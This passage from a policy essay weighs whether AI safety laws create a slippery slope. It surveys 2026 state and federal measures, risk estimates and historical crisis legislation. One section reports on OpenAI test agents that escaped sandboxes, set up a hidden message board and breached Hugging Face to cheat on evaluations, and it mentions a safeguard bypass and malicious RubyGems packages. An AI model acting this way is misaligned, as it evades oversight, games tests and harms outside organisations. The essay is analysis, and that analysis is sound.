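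Ball's argument is much better than a bare warning about big government, because he names the people who would push for expansion and what each would gain. His first step has some support, since the NIH committee took up gene therapy as its original work ran out. But his scenario needs an office with little to do, a powerful complaint, a pretext and a grateful legislature, and he doesn't say how likely any of them is. The first already looks doubtful, because the AI incidents of 2026 would have given the Division plenty of its own work, although Ball expected bodies such as the FBI to take over real emergencies.

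A reader replied in the comments that minimal regulation might prevent something worse, because if a scandal broke and no agency existed, politicians would panic and write a broader law subject to the same pressures. Volokh makes the same point in his footnote, that refusing A can itself bring about B.

Neither forecast was tested in California, because legislators removed the Division from the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed what was left on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection supports a wider law, so it could offer the engineer little reassurance.

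### From transparency to audits

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It gives no official the power to block a model. If momentum matters, the defeat of SB 1047 should have hurt the next bill. Perhaps it did, since SB 53 required much less, but the defeat stopped the campaign for a year at most.

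New York's RAISE Act shows how one state's AI law can make the next state's both easier to pass and milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating amendments that removed that ban and replaced much of the text with California's approach. The law takes effect in January 2027, with an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, though in New York California's influence has so far narrowed a law.

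Illinois then went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and adds outside audits. The sequence looks like a slippery slope, in which lawmakers first make developers describe their precautions and then have those precautions checked.

However, supporters of these laws had wanted audits from the beginning. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed would have required annual audits by an outside firm, and a draft of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030. Legislators settled for transparency when they could not get more. Their earlier wins may have encouraged them to try again for the audits they already wanted.

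Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said openly that his company saw transparency as a first step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he writes that many safety advocates had concentrated on measures that would "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future", because nothing stronger seemed possible. Evidence gathered through transparency would later help legislators aim binding rules at the worst risks. Opponents who called SB 53 a first step toward stricter rules were therefore right about what Anthropic, one of the bill's main corporate supporters, hoped for.

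But Amodei seems to have changed his mind for reasons other than disclosure under the law. His main evidence that binding rules are now necessary is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to exploit software flaws alarmed banks and governments. He would presumably have known about that without SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315 can't have been a response to the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. On 10 June, a month before the attack, Amodei had already listed it among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. Alarm about Mythos might have led to it instead. California's further AI laws of September 2026 came after the attack, Mythos and SB 53, so we can't tell from their timing which mattered most. Audit laws would probably have come anyway, and the transparency laws probably made them somewhat quicker to write.

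The European Union has moved in the other direction by delaying part of its AI Act. The 2024 law set strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of the postponed rules concern everyday uses of AI, not catastrophic risk, and the EU kept its separate duties for general-purpose models. Still, companies and governments that disliked the Act gained enough support to delay rules that had already become law.

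American state laws have provoked a similar reaction. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. It adds that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

### From a voluntary review to an export ban

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but the executive branch did a good deal in 2026 without one.

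President Trump planned to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June asks some developers to let the government review their frontier models for 30 days before release, but it requires no licence or permit. The White House's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

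Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless described the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. The order set up a review window and secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, and a later government could require developers to use them. This is the cost-lowering slope again, because most of what compulsory review needs would already be in place.

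Some politicians immediately called for stricter rules. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Senator Josh Hawley said "I would go farther" and promoted his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal to make reporting and monitoring mandatory. The order gave Hawley an occasion to advertise his proposal, but that is weak evidence of momentum, because the two senators had introduced the bill in September 2025 and Congress had not passed it by December 2026.

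Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to impose a binding requirement on Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers.

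Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the ban followed a warning from Amazon, which said it had found a way round the safeguards that separate Fable from the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had the same weakness. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

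The government has not published the letter's legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials have often used that law to send chip companies private letters about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

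A prediction that voluntary review would soon become compulsory would have come true, but not for the reason predicted. The June order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release, and the department didn't need any from it. The order may have made officials more willing to act, but Amazon's warning would have done that too, and ten days is little time for a habit to form.

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told followers he didn't object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

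### An accord and a warning

On 29 September Trump announced an accord with six technology companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

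Unusually, the accord mentions its own possible next step. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, opponents will have a hard time arguing that the rules are unworkable, because the companies will already have promised to follow them. But companies can also use their promises to argue against a law, by saying that they already do what it would require.

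In October the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the companies were taking on duties without any new limits on the government. No statute specifies which agency judges a developer, what counts as a failure or how the developer can appeal. According to Cato, Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on AI, had said the government would probably reimpose export controls on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato feared that any president could use this discretion to punish a company for a model he considered too "woke".

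Cato goes too far when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain label and won one of its two cases, though a judge would find it much harder to examine a secret export letter. Cato usually sides with the engineer in arguments about state power. But here it complains that officials have too much freedom because Congress has written no rules, and refusing to legislate would leave them with that freedom.

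### What Amodei asked for in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the frontier. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers need to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

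Anthropic's CEO widened his proposals considerably in less than six months. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November he also wanted officials to be able to block training and use inside a company, and wanted the tests to cover "other key national security risks."

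The engineer should worry more about that last phrase than about the length of the list. Four named risks give officials narrow grounds to act, and a judge can check whether they have stayed within them. The government used "national security" to justify both the export letter and the supply-chain label. Amodei does ask for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, which is an improvement on how the government treated his own company. But a fair procedure restrains officials less when the grounds for action are broad.

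The speed limit has a similar weakness. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The conservative site Hot Air (2026), which opposes the plan, says it would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. If so, officials could turn the delay into a near-ban without asking Congress, unless the statute set a maximum.

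The growth of Amodei's list does not show a law creating a slippery slope, because Congress passed nothing between June and November. He says AI is advancing faster than before, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed serious incidents in the meantime. He also mentions that the September accord had called for steps like his embedded evaluators. The accord may have made these easier to propose, although Anthropic had already committed to them.

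Others want to go further still. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responds to the essay by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's own scenario, Plan A, puts an international agreement first. The engineer can fairly say that some supporters of a first law already have a second one in mind. As with Krauthammer's assault-weapons ban, this is evidence of what they want, but they may not get it.

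So far there is little sign of others rallying behind Amodei's proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. The prospects for legislation improved mainly because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. One academic told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, while another expected Trump to veto whatever Congress passed, which would take a two-thirds vote in both houses to override.

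### The capture charge

David Sacks has a different explanation for Anthropic's campaign. In October 2025, while he was still Trump's AI adviser, he accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it was shaping rules to serve the company they are supposed to restrain. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

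The charge is both that Anthropic would gain from the rules it supports and that a first law would give it and its allies the means to get more.

The first claim is plausible for audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic already works with evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra. Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If it costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $100 million.

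A legislature can avoid hurting start-ups by exempting small companies. The main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Sacks's complaint about start-ups doesn't fit either law well. Hot Air quotes a critic who says that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and the critic puts today's largest models at about 10²⁷. The draft is unpublished, as far as the critic's account shows, but if he is right, the law would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation used for the leading ones. The effect on start-ups would depend on whether the draft also exempts companies with low revenue.

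The charge of regulatory capture fits the speed limit less well. Delaying the use of a new model for research hurts the developer with the best model most and gives the others time to catch up, so Anthropic would gain from the rule only when it was behind. In 2026 the government also took harsher action against Anthropic than against any other AI developer, which we would not expect if the company had captured its regulators.

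Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This addresses the fear that testing would ruin the industry, but not the fear of regulatory capture, because an industry can thrive while newcomers stay out. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Flying is extremely safe, but two companies build most of the world's large airliners. Certification is only one reason the market is so concentrated, but it makes entry expensive for a third company.

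Companies can also use their influence to get weaker rules. Eight days before Amodei's June essay, OpenAI published its own proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. A law like that could please every large developer and make further regulation less likely, since states could no longer experiment. Sacks himself seems to have helped weaken the June executive order with a phone call.

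The second claim, about a lasting shift of power, will be easier to test in a few years. If Sacks is right, the auditing firms and large developers that gain from the Illinois law should lobby to extend it to smaller companies. If they don't lobby, or lobby to raise the thresholds, he was wrong about the slope even if he was right about Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) correctly predicted that Amodei's June plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance, but those accusations alone aren't evidence of which way the lobbying will go.

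### Scoring the predictions

The table separates predictions that came true through an AI law or agreement from those that came true in some other way.

| Date | Prediction | Score in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Ball: an office for frontier models will be drawn into other uses of AI | Too early to tell | California never opened the office, and New York's law takes effect in 2027 |
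| Spring 2024 | Ball's reader: without a minimal law, a scandal will bring a broader and worse one | Too early to tell | No legislature has passed a panic law, though the export letter was hasty and broad |
| 2025 | Anthropic: transparency first, then binding rules as the risks become clear | Borne out in Illinois, mostly by another route | Supporters already wanted audits, and Mythos caused alarm |
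| October 2025 | Sacks: Anthropic's campaign for state laws damages start-ups | Not borne out for the frontier laws | The main duties in California and New York fall on large companies |
| June 2026 | Ropes & Gray: voluntary federal review will have mandatory implications | Borne out by another route | The Commerce Department used export controls |
| June 2026 | OpenAI: government approval of customers might become the default | Too early to tell | The government had lifted its controls on Anthropic by July, but could impose them again |
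| August 2026 | Sacks: Amodei's plan means a "DMV for AI" | Too early to tell | Congress has not passed it |
| September 2026 | Hanson: rules for frontier companies will have to spread to most computing | Too early to tell | No American law has yet followed falling costs in this way |
| September 2026 | The accord: voluntary controls may become law | Too early to tell | Congress has not acted |
| October 2026 | Cato: a president could use his discretion to punish a model's opinions | Too early to tell | Judge Lin had already found that officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism |

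None of the ten claims has clearly come true through an AI safety law, but seven are too recent to judge or depend on laws that don't yet exist. Ball gave his forecast 10 to 20 years, and the engineer gave hers 10. Some of the claims are also closer to complaints or hopes than forecasts, and a stricter judge might exclude them.

A critic could reasonably dispute the third row, because SB 53 and RAISE gave Illinois lawmakers a text to build on and perhaps the confidence to use it. But even if we scored that prediction as borne out through the law, the slope would have led from publishing safety plans to having someone check them. It would not yet have led to the censorship or control over who may compute that some people feared.

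### Which powers officials have turned on developers

The abuses that people have alleged so far are more informative about the route that B might take.

| Alleged abuse | Power that officials used or threatened to use |
|---|---|
| Labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused the military's terms | Two laws on the security of government supplies |
| Threatening to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions | The Defense Production Act of 1950 |
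| Cutting off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | No statute, only a request |
| Planning to treat a model's ideological bias as deception | The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 |

Some of these actions may have been justified. Amazon's warning about Fable could have been serious, and if the government believed it, officials would have had to act quickly. But Just Security reports speculation that officials singled out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute, and Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the company and the administration had been in conflict for most of the year. Whatever the motive, every power in the table either is older and more general than any AI safety law or has no basis in statute.

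It would be a mistake to conclude that AI safety laws are hard to abuse. The officials in these disputes worked for the federal government, which has no such law, so they could not have abused one. The state laws are also too new to have much of a record. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. If officials abused it once a year on average, at random times, the chance of a clean record so far would still be

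$$e^{-11/12}\approx 0.40.$$

Even so, rejecting Amodei's law would leave all five routes in the table open. Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be left with only private, one-off orders.

Even if Congress gave an agency the power to block dangerous models after a hearing, an impatient official could still skip the hearing and send the developer an export-control letter. The new procedure would protect developers only if the same law barred officials from using export controls to block a release for reasons the agency was supposed to assess.

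## What withholding safety powers costs

Refusing an AI safety power has a cost if the power would have prevented serious harm, and the engineer should count that cost as carefully as she counts the risk of compute permits. If *C* is a catastrophe caused by AI, refusing A raises its chance by

$$P(C\mid \text{not-}A)-P(C\mid A).$$

The difference can be zero no matter how dangerous AI is, because some powers would have no effect on the danger. It is negative if the power makes a catastrophe more likely.

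In 2024, eight members of Congress dismissed the worries behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. By late 2026, there was much more evidence for those worries.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. In one test, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products.

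OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents could install software from an internal server, and on 12 May one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. The server became a message board, and two weeks later an agent found a way to reach the internet through it. Some staff noticed in late May, but those who handled a later outage did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided to let the test run.

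OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, which wiped the message board, and restarted its tests. The agents soon had a message board and internet access again. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

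Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were looking for test answers, and most already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scoring system would reject it. Almost all the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

The attack shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for weeks without realising it, and that a hard test can be enough to lead them to attack. The damage was modest. The agents took some private data and credentials, but nobody was hurt and some agents refused to take part, so the attack doesn't show that AI systems will try to kill people.

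### Other breaches and tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that more than 141,000 test runs were reviewed, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. That is rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several. Meta has disclosed a similar breach.

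OpenAI had other incidents. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also mentions a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provides evidence that doesn't depend on companies' accounts. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers got round the safeguards of every system they examined, although the time they needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Models also outscored PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Good advice on an experiment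 is a long way from a working pathogen, and many of the hacking tasks had no defenders trying to stop the model, whereas Hugging Face did.

### Which powers would have stopped the attack

| Power | Could it have prevented the attack? | Could it have revealed the danger sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Only if an early report had led someone to stop the tests | Yes, if it covered escapes that had not yet harmed anyone |
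| Audits | Perhaps, if auditors had examined internal tests | Yes |
| Mandatory testing with power to block release | No, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved | Perhaps, if inspectors had watched the internal tests |
| Licensing | Yes, if the licence required monitoring of internal tests and OpenAI complied | Yes |
| Chip registration | No | No |
| Limits on releasing weights | No | No |

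California already had a reporting law, but a state official told a hearing in August that the attack fell below its threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois use the same definition. OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office but didn't report the RubyGems incident.

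LawAI recommends that California require a report whenever a model bypasses its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. Under that rule and the state's existing 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff saw in late May by about mid-June, nearly a month before the attack. This would have helped only if the staff had recognised the importance of what they saw and an official had acted on the report.

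The most useful measure would have been a rule requiring developers to monitor their internal tests, which might have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls of its ordinary products. Someone would also have had to be willing to stop a test, since the alert on 27 June had no effect. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

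Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes his bill would have covered the attack. He may be right, since it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. But the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and LawAI notes that public data don't show whether the main model involved was that large.

A law that only required more testing could have made things worse, because the attack happened during the kind of test such a law would require. The law would also need rules for containing the models.

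Earlier reporting might have helped with the other incidents. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed one, so a report in June might have led it to look sooner. A report on RubyGems in May could have led officials to ask about OpenAI's other agents.

These incidents don't strengthen the case for the chip register, which is useful for finding developers that nobody knows about. Everyone knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had large clusters, and none of the incidents involved an unknown developer. Based on the evidence from 2026, refusing the register would have done little harm, while refusing audits or a duty to monitor internal tests may have done a good deal.

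### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Hacking a company to cheat on a test is far from a catastrophe, and estimates of how likely AI is to cause one differ widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the danger for over 20 years, has put it above 95%.

Survey estimates are less extreme. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these numbers are clearly not careful measurements. Only about 15% of the researchers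 invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) to spend months debating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist ended at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own subject, but both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. These errors don't prove that either group misjudged the danger, but they are a reason to trust the lower figure less.

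Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of past extinctions, and the estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds and showed them examples of very unlikely events, their typical estimate fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million.

Suppose audits would reduce the risk by a tenth. I have no evidence for that figure and use it only to show the arithmetic. If the superforecasters are right, audits would lower the chance of extinction by 0.038 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, audits would then save about three million lives on average, or 24 million if the specialists are right instead.

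Even the smaller number would justify a heavy administrative burden. But the result depends entirely on the made-up assumption that audits would cut the risk by a tenth. If audits distracted safety researchers and raised the risk by a tenth instead, the same calculation would give an expected loss of three million lives. The engineer could also argue against granting the power by multiplying a tiny chance of permanent tyranny by an equally enormous harm. The estimates are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a legislator can't use them to decide which power to grant.

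### Laws passed after disasters

One of Dean Ball's readers warned that refusing a modest law could lead to a broader one after a scandal. The case for the modest law is stronger if it would also have made the disaster behind the scandal less likely, but both claims need evidence.

American drug law is the classic example. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. No law required the company to check that the mixture was safe, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol.

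A bill to strengthen the law had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and the law passed in June 1938. It was broader than the bill they had neglected, but that bill lacked the safety requirement, so passing it earlier would probably not have prevented the deaths. The new law was fairly restrained, since a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object within a fixed period, probably in part because legislators had five years of drafts to work from.

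In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used the new requirement to hold back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies in other countries. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that drugs work, though the scandal had been about safety. This fits the claim that laws passed in a crisis go beyond the problem that prompted them, but a broader law is harmful only if the extra powers are bad.

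The Patriot Act only partly fits the argument. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, only one senator voted against it, and it gave officials several powers they had wanted for years. But the United States already had extensive surveillance powers, so the act wasn't the result of a refusal to grant any. The select-agent register didn't prevent a broad law after the anthrax letters either. Granting a first power may make a disaster less likely, but legislators can still panic if one happens.

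Sometimes a crisis law is too weak. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes how Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, after all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded and about 150 people died or went missing. The act told inspectors to make sure boilers were safe without defining "safe". In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers and had been racing a rival. Congress passed a much stricter act 33 days later, with detailed standards and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement was still patchy, and in 1865 the overloaded *Sultana* exploded, killing more than 1,700 people. A central inspection service followed in 1871.

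The engineer could call this 14-year move from inspection to licensing a slippery slope, but it continued because the earlier laws had failed to save lives, and each step seems to have been an improvement.

The Hugging Face attack has already started a milder version of this process. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it now wants SB 53 extended to cover models in training and testing. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments. LawAI wants those amendments to let the state add new kinds of reportable incident without another vote. The engineer distrusts this sort of flexible clause.

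Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so it is weak evidence of how legislators would react to thousands of deaths. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, legislators can't count on learning what to do from a series of small disasters, as they could with steamboats.

### Power in private hands

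The engineer fears that officials will decide who may use computing power. If governments stay out, a few companies may end up making similar decisions, because very few can afford to train a frontier model. These companies choose who may use their best systems and on what terms, and they can use those systems themselves before anyone else.

Companies also decide how much the public learns. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. They see this as a problem for democracy as well as safety, because governments can't respond to systems they know nothing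 about.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a worse possibility. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might not need that cooperation. The group could be a company's leaders or a government, so this danger is a reason to limit both.

Refusing safety powers isn't the main cause of this concentration, since chips and electricity are expensive with or without a register. A licensing system could increase it by keeping out new companies. Reporting and audits, by contrast, would show outsiders what the largest developers were doing but wouldn't protect those developers from competition. If the engineer dislikes concentrated power wherever it is, she has a reason to support reporting and audits that is unrelated to extinction.

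### How regulation could raise the risk

Withholding a safety power does no net harm if the power would have done more harm than good. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case about regulation through four short stories. In the first, a safety researcher is worried about a new model's abilities, but her manager orders her to work on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes it. In the second, officials refuse computing time to safety researchers while approving requests from arms manufacturers, whose paperwork is easier to process. In the third, America bans most AI research and loses it to countries that care less about safety. In the fourth, licensing destroys open-source AI and leaves three companies running most of the economy.

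The author presents these as patterns rather than predictions, and invented stories can't show how often such things happen. But events in 2026 give the first pattern some support. Lawmakers had concentrated on released models and on harm that had already occurred. The attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a compliance team could have followed the law perfectly and still missed it.

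A misdirected rule can also last a long time. From 1865, British law required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle on the road, at first with a red flag. Parliament didn't exempt light motor cars until 1896. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for AI in which acting early may entrench poor rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The risk of entrenchment is a stronger argument against detailed technical standards than against reporting, which would help legislators find out which standards they need.

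Another objection is that people learn to make AI safe by building it. OpenAI's investigators learned how agents collude, and how well monitoring detects collusion, from models powerful enough to collude. Research on weaker models might have missed the problem. This is a serious objection to a long ban on training, but hardly one to monitoring or reporting, which would make each experiment more informative.

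### Whether companies will restrain themselves

Opponents of new powers can also point out that developers already have reasons to be careful. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and required monitoring for many more of its tests. State attorneys general began investigating, and the company could face lawsuits.

This restraint is real, but most of it came after the attack, and it will last only as long as the company is willing to maintain it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

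Liability has two further weaknesses. Victims need to know whom to sue, but Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them far too little reason to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large disasters, but no court could compensate people for the largest ones.

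### Controls that could cause a conflict

Strict controls might cause a different kind of catastrophe. If the United States tried to stop China from training frontier models, China might see this as an attempt to keep it permanently weaker. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly because its leaders expected to run out of fuel. They already had plans for conquest, but the embargo gave them a reason to act quickly.

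An unregulated race could be dangerous for the same reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country which thought its rival was about to gain overwhelming power through AI would probably try to sabotage the rival's project, and might attack its data centres. Inspections agreed by both sides could reduce that fear, but controls imposed by one side could increase it.

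The risk of war is therefore a strong reason to be careful with export bans and remote shutdowns aimed at other countries, but not to reject a rule requiring American companies to monitor their own tests, since no foreign government would feel threatened by it.

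## What evidence should decide

To decide whether to support the chip register, the engineer has to put the harm it would prevent and the harm it might lead to on the same scale. Let *N* be the register's net benefit on its own, meaning the harm it prevents minus what it costs. Let *H* be the harm that compute permits, her feared outcome (B), would do. If the government grants the register (A), the expected result is

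$$N-P(B\mid A)\,H,$$

and if it refuses, the expected result is

$$-P(B\mid \text{not-}A)\,H.$$

She should therefore oppose the register when

$$\big[P(B\mid A)-P(B\mid \text{not-}A)\big]\times H > N.$$

The part in brackets is the added probability of B. Dividing *N* by *H* gives the break-even point, the largest added probability she should accept.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe would be a loss of 100. Over ten years a new power would lower the chance of one by half a percentage point, and it would cost 0.1 in paperwork and delay. Its net benefit is

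$$0.005\times 100-0.1=0.4.$$

If B would do 20 units of harm, the break-even added probability is 0.4/20, or 2%. If B would do 80, it is 0.5%.

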